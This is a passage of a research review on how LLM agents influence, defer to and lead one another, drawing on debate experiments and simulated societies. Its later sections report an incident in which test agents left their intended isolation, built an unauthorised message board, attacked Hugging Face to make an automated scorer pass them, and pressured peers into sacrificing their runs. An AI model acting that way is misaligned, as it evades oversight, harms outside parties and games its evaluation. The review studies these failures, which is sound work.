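Oddly, either instruction reduced the influence of the side that received it by 3 to 4 points. Part of the prompt itself, such as the line setting agents' agreeableness to neutral, may have made them easier to sway. A prompt that set all five traits to neutral would test this and give a fairer baseline for the agreeableness results.

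In the study by Xu and colleagues, agents told to be extraverted generally wrote longer explanations but did not consistently gain influence. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that meaningless filler makes a message more persuasive. The extra length may have been too small to have the same effect, since Xu and colleagues told all their agents to be brief.

Other researchers have found that confidence does matter. Qu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models changed their answers more often when their peers appeared more confident and when the models themselves were less confident. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, likewise describe the work of Cho and colleagues as showing that conformity depends on a model's confidence relative to its peers'.

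To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment would have to change only how confidently an agent states an answer and its supporting argument, for both right and wrong answers. Qu and colleagues come fairly close with a test that varied how many of six invented peers committed to an answer, while the rest said they were unsure. The committed answers were evenly balanced between right and wrong. Models changed their own answers 25.3% of the time when all six peers were unsure and 34.9% when all six committed.

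Most of that increase came from two of the four models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 7.4% to 31.4% and Mistral 7B from 44.3% to 60.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly. The unsure peers also didn't name an answer, so the models had nothing to adopt from them. The experiment shows that a definite answer has more effect than none, but not whether "it is certainly B" has more effect than "I think it may be B".

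*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a design with a different weakness. One agent argues forcefully for a false answer and expresses no doubt, another explains the true answer neutrally, and a third decides between them. The two debaters have the same word limit, and the judge sees their arguments in random order. But the forceful agent is always wrong, so a judge that chooses its answer might be responding to its tone or might have chosen wrongly regardless of tone. To separate these explanations, the design would need matching debates in which the forceful agent is right.

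If agents do follow confident colleagues, they are relying on a poor sign of correctness, at least when confidence is stated as a number. Hao and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, agents reported an average confidence of 99.5 out of 100 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, an agent's confidence in the second round correlated at just 0.10 with correctness, but at 0.69 with its own confidence in the first round. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

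Comparing confidence between different models is also unreliable. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, found that raw confidence scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing agents knew more. Under one scoring method, GPT-4o-mini had much lower confidence than its partner Phi even when GPT-4o-mini was right and Phi was wrong. Discussion can make confidence more misleading. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points in those that ended with the right one.

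A capable partner can correct an agent that speaks first and confidently but is wrong. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes debates between two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, about cause and effect. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and its partner then corrected it. DeepSeek-R1, the less accurate model, benefited from these corrections more often. The count doesn't show how often confident errors are corrected, because that would also require the number that went uncorrected.

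## The view that agents compromise instead of ranking one another

On the fourth view, agents give every member's opinion some weight and settle in the middle. Usually no agent gets its way, whereas the first three views all expect one to. When a team fails, it is usually because its members defer too little to the agent that knows most. Pappu and colleagues make the main case for this view, using flat teams of four agents. Each agent first answers alone. The agents then discuss the question for four rounds, in a speaking order that changes at random, and each gives a final answer. The majority answer becomes the team's answer.

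### Teams with one informed member

Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be for survival after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student body president, and the facts known to every member point to the wrong ranking. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its correct place, so an item that belongs first but is ranked third adds two. Random rankings have an average error of about 75 with 15 items and 5 with four.

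The agents ran on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. Some teams learned who the expert was and others did not. The researchers also tested the expert alone, and teams in which all four members had the expert's information. The table gives the average errors:

| Task | Expert alone | Team that doesn't know who the expert is | Team that knows | Team of four experts |
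|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

These errors show how much of each team's shortfall comes from failing to identify the expert and how much from failing to use it. On the moon task, naming the expert didn't help, so the whole loss of about 10 points comes from failing to use the expert. On the sea task, failing to identify the expert accounts for about 1 point and failing to use it for 9. The split is more even on the student president task, at 1.5 points for identification and 2.0 for use.

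The last column shows that four experts did about as well together as one did alone. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that discussion garbles whatever the agents know, although the check had only nine runs per task.

Pappu and colleagues also spread the expert information across all four members and compared the team with a single agent that had all the information. The team could match that agent only by pooling what its members knew. Telling the team who knew what reduced its excess error from 66% to 17% on the student president task, but only from 113% to 110% on the moon task.

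These agents can defer to an expert, but it takes a very forceful instruction. The prompt that named a single expert already told agents to adopt the expert's whole ranking as a baseline, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. A stronger prompt, which the researchers found by automated search, told agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. It reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert.

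Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which human groups performed as well as their best member once they knew who it was. Their own study included no human groups, and the studies of pairs who weighted each other's opinions too equally suggest that people don't always match their best member either.

### Compromise in the transcripts

To find out what went wrong, Pappu and colleagues took about 30 conversations per task from teams that knew who the expert was, and had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the messages about disagreements with the expert's ranking. It could label a non-expert's message as deference or compromise, and an expert's as persistence or flexibility. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

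In one conversation about the moon, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another non-expert said both sides had a point and proposed eighth place.

The table shows how the number of messages of each kind correlated with the team's shortfall. A positive number means that teams with more such messages did worse.

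| Kind of message | Moon | Sea | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert compromises | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert persists | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives ground | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The results on two of the tasks fit the theory well, apart from a weak result for persistence on the moon task. On the sea task, none of the correlations is statistically significant, even though teams fell short by about as many points as on the moon task. The correlations also don't show whether compromise causes the errors. A team whose members start far from the expert has more to disagree about, so it may compromise more and end up with a larger error even if compromising does no harm.

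### Larger teams and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that the shortfall grew with team size, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59, all statistically significant. Every team had one expert, so each extra member was another non-expert.

Simple averaging would produce this pattern, and it would also protect a team from a bad member. Suppose one agent puts an item in 12th place, all the others put it in 4th, and the team takes the average:

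| Team size | Average place | Error if 12th is correct | Error if 4th is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

As the team grows, the lone agent has less effect, which hurts the team if the agent is an expert and helps if it is a saboteur. Coordination problems could also explain why larger teams did worse. Testing a team of eight experts would help separate the two explanations, since averaging would not hurt such a team.

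Pappu and colleagues also tested teams with a saboteur, an agent that was given the worst possible ranking and told to damage the team's performance. The other agents had no special information. On both survival tasks, these teams did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur. The researchers hypothesize that the blending of views that reduces an expert's influence also reduces an adversary's, but they ran only three trials per condition.

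An older experiment shows how averaging could let one stubborn agent sway a team. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked them to agree on one. Without further instructions, the agents usually moved to the average of everyone's current numbers. When the researchers told one agent to be stubborn, the group moved toward that agent's number.

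If one of n agents never changes its position and the others move to the group average every round, their distance from the stubborn agent shrinks each round to (n − 1)/n of what it was. In a team of four, each round leaves three quarters of the distance, so after four rounds the others have moved about 68% of the way to the stubborn agent's position (1 − 0.75⁴).

If the saboteurs in the survival tasks did not change their rankings, repeated averaging should therefore have caused serious damage. The small losses suggest that the other agents did something besides average. They may have noticed that the saboteur's ranking, the worst possible one, made no sense, or the final vote may have excluded the saboteur. A saboteur with a plausible but mistaken ranking would be a harder test.

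The hardest test would be to name the saboteur as the expert, because a team that readily follows an expert will also follow an impostor unless it can tell them apart. On the moon task, full deference to a genuine expert would reduce error by about 10 points. If a blending team with a saboteur had an error of 35 (an invented figure), following the saboteur to the worst possible ranking, which has an error of 112, would add 77 points. Full deference would then reduce average error only if the named expert were genuine at least 89% of the time, since 0.89 × 10 roughly equals 0.11 × 77. An impostor who gave a less inaccurate ranking would lower that threshold, but would also be harder to detect.

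### Questions with only one right answer

Agents can compromise when ranking items, but many decisions have no middle option. A team can put a heater in eighth place to satisfy everyone. If half its members want to store data in one system and half in another, though, it usually has to pick one. Critics of the fourth view can reply that compromise on a ranking is weak evidence of how agents behave when a team must choose a single plan.

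Pappu and colleagues' other experiments partly support this reply. They gave teams of four different models, some including GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly alone. If no model had, it was the one with the best overall accuracy. A team that always adopted the expert's answer would reach the accuracy in the last column:

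| Benchmark | Best single model | Team that doesn't know who the expert is | Team that knows | Always following the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

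Teams that knew who the expert was fell short by 3.7% to 24.2%, calculated from the results table in Pappu and colleagues' paper. The paper's text gives 6.3% to 41.1% for these teams, but in the table that range is calculated from the teams that did not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, the 41.1% is (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5, which uses the score of the teams that did not know.

Telling teams which member was the expert closed between 41% and 80% of the gap on four of the five benchmarks, and none of it on MMLU-Pro. Failure to identify the expert was the larger problem on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, while failure to use the expert was larger on the other two. On the ranking tasks, failure to use the expert had been much more clearly the main problem. The type of question may not fully explain this difference, because the benchmark teams also ran on stronger models. With 100 questions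 per benchmark, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

Informed teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but this comparison overstates their ability because the expert's name was a strong hint about the correct answer. On SimpleQA, the prompt included a statement that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. In practice, a team would rarely have such a hint. Teams without it scored slightly below their best model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500.

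When agents can't blend their answers, they can still give an expert too little weight by outvoting it, as the two weaker agents did in the earlier three-agent example, or by talking it out of a correct answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined debates on two question sets, counting those that began with the agents divided and at least one of them right. In pairs, 55% to 86% of these debates ended without both agents being correct, and in groups of three, 27% to 52% ended without all three being correct. These figures include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing, so they overstate how often a correct agent gave way.

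Yao and colleagues also used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable. Without a judge, groups did worst when every agent was highly agreeable and best when they mixed agreeable agents with ones willing to dissent. So a tendency to seek agreement can hurt a group even when there is no middle position to take.

### Agents that did form a pecking order

Some agents that can't use language do rank one another. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. Six of these agents repeatedly met in random pairs to play a game called Chicken.

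Each player chooses "hawk" or "dove". Two doves get 0 each and two hawks lose 10 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 5 and the dove loses 2. If an opponent plays hawk with probability q, playing hawk earns 5(1 − q) − 10q on average and playing dove earns −2q. Hawk is better only if q is below 5/13, or about 38%. An agent therefore learns to play dove against an opponent that usually plays hawk, which makes hawk more rewarding for that opponent. A small early difference can grow until one agent always gives way to the other.

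Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 of their populations settled into a dominance hierarchy. The populations formed 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The agents all used the same learning method and none had any special ability, so their ranks reflected accidents of early play rather than competence.

The ranks could also outlast the agents that created them. When the researchers put two trained agents among four untrained ones, the untrained agents reproduced a median of 80% of the original relationships among themselves, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

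### Why language-model agents might behave differently

Pappu and colleagues' agents might compromise because they have no competing payoffs, because they remember little about one another, or because their training made them cooperative. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the tasks where the agents compromised.

The most obvious difference is in the payoffs. All members of a Pappu team share one result, so an agent gains nothing by getting its way. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine GPT-3.5 agents rival interests. The agents needed food to survive and could farm, trade or rob. An agent being robbed could resist or submit. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler.

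That result shows that language-model agents can form a hierarchy, but the rules accounted for much of it. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. The prompts also told agents to be self-interested and to care about status. Dai and colleagues did not test a version with shared payoffs, so they did not isolate the effect of rivalry.

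Other simulations suggest that payoffs alone may not be enough to turn agents against one another. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in two economic games when they played several rounds and one side could gain without the other losing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o agents competing for resources mostly shared them and only occasionally attacked.

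Dai and colleagues tested memory directly. Their agents normally remembered their last 30 interactions, and those with shorter memories forgot their defeats, kept fighting and took longer to unite under a ruler (a correlation of −0.38 across 83 runs). With only one day of memory, uniting took more than 90 days on average, compared with 21 days in a typical baseline run, and sometimes no ruler emerged.

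Memory less clearly explains the contrast with Rachum and colleagues' agents, which saw only their current opponent's identity and kept no record of past games. Their networks stored what they had learned about each opponent. When the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's identity with a random one, dominance relationships weakened. This shows that agents must recognize one another to form ranks, which is different from remembering a conversation. Pappu and colleagues' agents could reread their whole discussion but had no history together before it began.

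Pappu and colleagues suspect that agents compromise because developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may teach them to accommodate every opinion. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) shows that training can make agents agree more often. Rewarding agents for reaching consensus raised the share of debates in which all three agreed from 13.4% to 43.4%. But this training rewarded agreement on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

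The closest test of ordinary training goes against the explanation. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared models from four families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the versions without this training gave way to mistaken peers at least as often as the versions with it. However, the models were small, and the experiment measured how often they switched to a wrong answer, not how often they compromised.

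*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), an exploratory study of simulated juries, links heavier training on human feedback to stubbornness. GPT-4o changed its position least readily, and Llama 4 Scout, which the study describes as more lightly trained, did so most readily. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about training. A better test would give the survival tasks to the same model before and after assistant training and count the compromises, provided the earlier version could follow the discussion.

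## Whether leaders emerge when no roles are assigned

The agents that compromised in Pappu and colleagues' experiments had only four rounds to discuss each question, which left little time for one to take charge. Longer projects give agents more reason to organize, because teammates may duplicate one another's work and the group must keep deciding what to try next. Researchers have examined two large sets of records from such projects. Among hundreds of teams that shared a forum, almost none developed a lasting leader, but on a message board where about 1,200 agents found one another without permission, several became coordinators within days.

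### What would count as a leader

To show that a leader emerged in a project, a researcher needs evidence that one agent gave a large share of the instructions over a long period and that other agents acted on them. Checking that they did so requires a log of their actions, because an agent can reply "understood" and then carry on as before. Even with a log, the researcher can't be sure the instructions made a difference, since the agents might have done the same thing without being told.

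The share of instructions an agent must give to count as a leader depends on the size of the group. In a team of two, one agent always gives at least half of the instructions. In a team of five, an equal share would be 20%, so a majority is stronger evidence of a leader, but it can still occur by chance when there are few instructions. If five agents were equally likely to give each of eight instructions, one of them would give five or more about 5% of the time. With 50 instructions, a majority would almost never occur by chance.

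### Five leaders in 707 forum runs

The twelve-hour forum projects run by Wang and colleagues are a good place to look for leaders because all the agents in a team had the same model, tools and prompt. The researchers told each agent in a note that it was one of several "independently attacking this exact task". They asked the agents to post clear successes and failures with the measured score, but let them choose whether to post or read at all.

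Wang and colleagues searched 166,831 posts from 707 runs by teams of 2 to 32 agents, all using the model Qwen3.8-27B. In 149 of the runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to teammates by name. One agent gave most of these instructions for the whole run in only five runs, or 0.7% of all 707. The most directive agent in a run typically gave about a third of the instructions.

These counts are approximate because they come from searching for words that usually express an instruction, then reading samples to refine the search. They also leave out orders addressed to the whole team, which a leader might well prefer to give. Still, leaders could be common only if the search missed a great many of them.

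Agents didn't defer to whoever was ahead on score, either. Wang and colleagues counted posts that agreed with a named teammate or rejected what it had said. The agent in the lead at the time received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections. Agreements were more than three times as common as rejections, both for the leading agent and for the rest of the team.

The leading agent may still have attracted extra attention. An equal share in a team of ten would be 10%, although the 17.5% figure covers teams of many sizes. Teammates also read the best-scoring agent's posts 1.26 times as often as they would have if they had read all agents equally, and the worst-scoring agents' posts 0.85 times as often.

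The best solution did spread. In one nine-agent run, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best answer within ten minutes of its being posted, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. An agent that copies a tested answer has good evidence that the answer works, so it doesn't need to trust the teammate's judgment about anything else. An agent in these teams could therefore have a lot of influence without being a leader.

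Teams also developed working habits without a leader. On the Borden Source Inversion task, agents began to announce which experiment they were about to run so that no teammate would duplicate it. Once one agent did this, 88% of its teammates followed, and 86% of the teams adopted the habit. It worked imperfectly. In two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, 43% of the announcements were for an untried experiment that the agent then ran within two minutes, and about a third were for one that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

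### How one agent took charge

All five teams with a lasting leader were small and worked on Borden Source Inversion, in which agents try to locate the hidden source of groundwater contamination. An answer consists of nine numbers, such as the source's position, size and concentration. Each agent can submit one answer for scoring every two minutes. Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full, from a five-agent team led by agent 2.

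About 85 minutes into the run, agent 4 found a promising region and posted a score of 56.7. Eight minutes later, agent 2 thanked agent 4 and proposed a way to divide the search. It listed settings that everyone should hold fixed, took some of the other settings to test itself and corrected a setting that agent 1 had planned to use.

Agent 2 soon began making rules for the whole team. When agents 0 and 1 disagreed about one direction of the search, it said it would settle the matter with a single test and stated in advance what each result would mean. After the test, it declared that direction closed for everyone.

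By the third hour, the team was improving its answer in small steps, and agent 2 organized the work so that teammates took turns. It listed the next steps, assigned each to a named teammate and changed the list when new results made that necessary. Teammates cited its posts as their plan. Agent 1 dropped its own model of the problem when a result contradicted it, and wrote that agent 2's approach had been right.

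The logs show that the other agents carried out these instructions. In one exchange, agent 3 opened a post that assigned it a step, and the scoring program recorded that step about three minutes later.

Almost five hours in, agents 2 and 4 submitted the same answer, which wasted a turn. Agent 2 then kept the main line of search for itself and told agent 4 to wait. Agent 4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes, or about 13 fewer over the roughly 50 minutes it mostly spent waiting. Agent 2 then took over the step that agent 4 had been waiting to perform, and agent 4 accepted this too.

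Agent 2 gave 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates, far more than chance would produce in a team of five. But its coordinating posts cover only about five of the run's twelve hours. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 in that time, and then to 73.05 by the end of the run without agent 2 coordinating. The team came fourth among ten five-agent runs on the task. One run can't show whether the team would have done better or worse without a leader.

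Agent 2 offered a plan when the team had a new result to build on and no agreed way to divide the work. It had no title, ran on the same model as the others and had not made the breakthrough, so this case doesn't fit neatly with the view that titles or greater capability decide whom agents follow.

A shortage of turns might partly explain why leaders appeared only on the Borden task, since a coordinator can prevent duplicate submissions. Shortage alone can't be enough, because another task, Dabic Gravity Inversion, allowed only one submission every 36 minutes and produced no lasting leader. The difference may be that a Borden answer is just nine numbers, so one agent can give another a complete piece of work in a single line. A Dabic submission is a whole program with a report, which is much harder to divide up that way. Researchers could test the effect of the shortage by changing only the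 waiting time between submissions on the Borden task.

### The founder, the successor and the breakthrough

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them ended up on a message board that one agent had set up without permission, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

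*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organized themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. A flaw in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in finding a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

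The records were so large that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes caught late. They warn that these agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. This could greatly affect any conclusion about leadership, so the figures below are rough.

Three agents became prominent in different ways:

| Agent | How it became prominent | What it did |
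|---|---|---|
| Founder (PHASEONE10841) | Posted the board's first message late on July 8 | Asked for help, and later passed on its notes |
| Successor | Arrived about ten hours later with the same task and a larger budget | Sent hundreds of assignments |
| JAN183411 | Achieved a technical breakthrough on July 11 | Assigned agents to parts of the attack |

The agent that started the message board did not run it. In its first message, it asked for ideas about its own task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder apparently thought they had discovered how to send messages independently, and didn't realize that its own post had prompted them.

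Speaking first did give the founder some influence. On July 9, it asked the board for help getting access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Other agents took up the search, which eventually led to the attack, but the founder did not direct their work.

The successor introduced itself by asking the founder for its notes. The founder agreed, reasoning that the newcomer had the same task and far more budget left, so it could take over the research. Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as the founder's designated successor, so another agent helped choose it, although no human did. It owed its position to the knowledge it inherited and to being expected to last longer than the founder. People in the experiments on status and leadership didn't have the second advantage, because all the members of a group normally stayed until the end.

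JAN183411 became a coordinator after it succeeded at a step in the attack that many other agents had been attempting. Along with an agent called LILY and some others, it then directed agents to particular parts of the work. Its case is closer to prestige, since it had just shown skill. But agents that made discoveries did not always become coordinators. Earlier that day, an agent called 38148c made the discovery that opened up the attack, but a different agent, MARB051, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organize the work.

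### How far a coordinator's instructions reached

While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when it was less active and other coordinators were busy with the attack. Wijk and colleagues call these estimates uncertain because they rest on two different ways of deciding which messages were assignments.

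No agent on the board came close to giving most of the instructions, so the board had no leader by Wang and colleagues' standard. That standard is too strict for a group with several hundred active agents. An equal share would be well under 1%, so an agent that gave even 5% of the instructions would be prominent.

An agent's share of assignments can also understate its reach, because the agents it instructs may pass work on. Suppose a coordinator gives ten assignments and each recipient gives two more. Thirty agents are then working on its plan, but the coordinator has written only a third of the instructions. Something similar happened on the board, where nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that could be traced back to the successor, sometimes through other agents. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17%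 to 48%.

Many agents were already working on the projects that the successor assigned them, so some of its instructions may have changed very little. The best evidence that it made a difference comes from experiments to learn how the scorer worked, which had largely stopped after the morning of July 9. The successor then made them a priority, put a series of agents in charge of them and told these agents to recruit volunteers. The experiments resumed, and early on July 11 one volunteer, with technical help from several others, obtained part of the information the group wanted.

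Other assignments came to nothing. An agent that the successor put in charge of another problem tried many approaches without making much progress.

Coordinators played a smaller part in the group's largest change of direction. On July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. The successor had not made that attack a priority and was never one of its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. Even so, most of these agents seem to have joined because a breakthrough looked useful to them, much as the forum teams copied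 a good solution without following its author.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents on the board also developed rules that gave one agent authority over a particular resource or decision. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, tell others to hold off on changing it, or veto a proposed action. Nobody could enforce these rules, so they worked only while agents chose to respect them.

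In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to put it back because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked at how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

The rules also sometimes had no practical effect. One agent announced a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to respond, and then went ahead. Another found that someone had apparently overwritten its work despite its request to hold off.

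Authority of this kind depends on knowing who wrote a message, but any agent on the board could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an action nobody had intended. Agents then began digitally signing important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed instruction apparently without checking the signature.

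### Pressure to sacrifice a run

Some experiments that coordinators wanted could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The agent might lose access to its own task, or have to end its run to send back information it would never see. The successor often assigned another agent to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left.

These recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment and wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to postpone the experiment for two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but appears to have gone ahead with the experiment.

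Even an agent with a lot of budget left gave in to pressure. It worried that it would forfeit its own chance of success, but agreed when others told it to go ahead. In an earlier case, an agent took a risk at another's urging, said it would report back and was never heard from again. The rest of the group warned against repeating the experiment.

The recruiters' main argument was that the volunteers had already disqualified themselves. The volunteers had seen the answer to their task in a way they weren't supposed to, and believed the scorer would check for this. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so some volunteers probably gave up runs they could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

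### Refusals

Agents sometimes declined to take part. One agent proposed the first experiments in which agents put themselves at risk, and several others then tried them. When the proposer's own turn came, it called off its attempt because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of the information.

Moral objections were less common. One agent recognized the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, and invited others to consent or veto. 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But 38148c's refusal was narrow, since it had made two of the main discoveries behind the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that moral concerns seldom changed what agents did.

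The veto shows that agents could respond to a peer that told them to stop, as well as to one that told them to act. But this agent had asked for permission, and the records contain much less evidence of agents stopping others that had not asked.

### What happened when the coordinators' runs ended

The group lost its coordinators in two different ways. The founder expected to run out of budget and handed over its notes in advance, so its successor could continue with what the board had learned. On July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at about 01:30, probably because an outside process ended their runs. An AI system had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them were gone by early that morning, when JAN183411 had been a coordinator for less than ten hours.

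Activity related to the attack then fell sharply. The loss of the group's leaders is only one possible cause. Many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, the attack had produced little of use for fooling the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on July 13. To isolate the effect of losing a leader, a researcher would have to end only the coordinators' runs in some groups and the runs of the same number of ordinary members in others.

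Some of the group's organization survived. Agents began signing their messages on July 13, after the main coordinators had gone, and a later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice. Rules can evidently spread and persist on such a board without the agents that once gave most of the orders.

### Simulated societies with built-in rules

Simulated societies run longer and give agents more chance to build a reputation, but their designers often supply the roles or the rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. The agents had lasting memories and kept records of their relationships with one another. They could propose new rules, share out resources or punish a member, and a proposal passed if at least 70% of the votes were in favor.

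The towns are limited evidence on whether leaders emerge without assigned roles, because each agent was given one, such as engineer, conflict mediator or "innovation leader". The role did not restrict what an agent could do, but it described how the agent should see its place in the group. The designers had also written a constitution and chosen the voting rule.

The towns differed only in the models that the agents ran on:

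| Model | Voting | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favor | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes cast | 0 |
| All four models mixed | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favor | 3 |

With the same constitution and roles, one town had an active government and another had none. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and report that the general pattern held, but the figures come from a single run of each.

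The voting figures don't show whether any town had a leader. If 98% of votes are in favor, the agents may be deferring to one member who writes most of the proposals, or they may approve whatever anyone suggests. The platform records every proposal and vote, so a researcher could check by calculating each agent's share of the proposals that passed. The researcher would also need to check whether those proposals were actually carried out. In the mixed town, the system marked a proposal to create a new agent as implemented, and the surviving agents prepared a welcome, but the new agent never appeared.

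Rules can make a single ruler nearly impossible or nearly inevitable. Under the 70% rule, an agent in a full vote of ten needs six others to vote with it every time. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, submission was permanent, which pushed agents toward a single ruler. Neither outcome is much evidence of what agents would do under rules they made themselves.

Akkil and colleagues also mention Project Sid, in which the company Altera AI placed large populations of agents in Minecraft and the agents spontaneously took on specialized roles. This is division of labor, which doesn't require anyone to give orders. The four Gemini agents that split up the work among themselves in the same game are a small example of it.

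### Comparing the cases

The settings differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain why coordinators appeared in one and hardly ever in another.

| | Forum teams | Message board | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 32 | About 1,200 in total | 10 per town |
| Length | 12 hours | About 5 days | 15 days |
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B | Mostly an OpenAI research model | Four models, separately and mixed |
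| Scarce resources | Turns to submit answers | Agents' remaining budgets, shared files | Energy and credits |
| Built in by designers | A forum and advice on posting | Nothing, since agents were meant to be isolated | Roles, a constitution and voting |
| Leadership | One agent gave most instructions in 5 of 707 runs | Several coordinators, each directing part of the work | Voting measured, but not leadership |

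Group size probably affects how agents lead. In a small team, one agent can follow everything and direct everyone, as agent 2 did for a few hours. On the message board, hundreds of agents worked on different projects, and coordinators directed parts of the work and relied on others to pass instructions on. But all five forum leaders came from small teams, perhaps partly because one agent can more easily give a majority of the instructions there.

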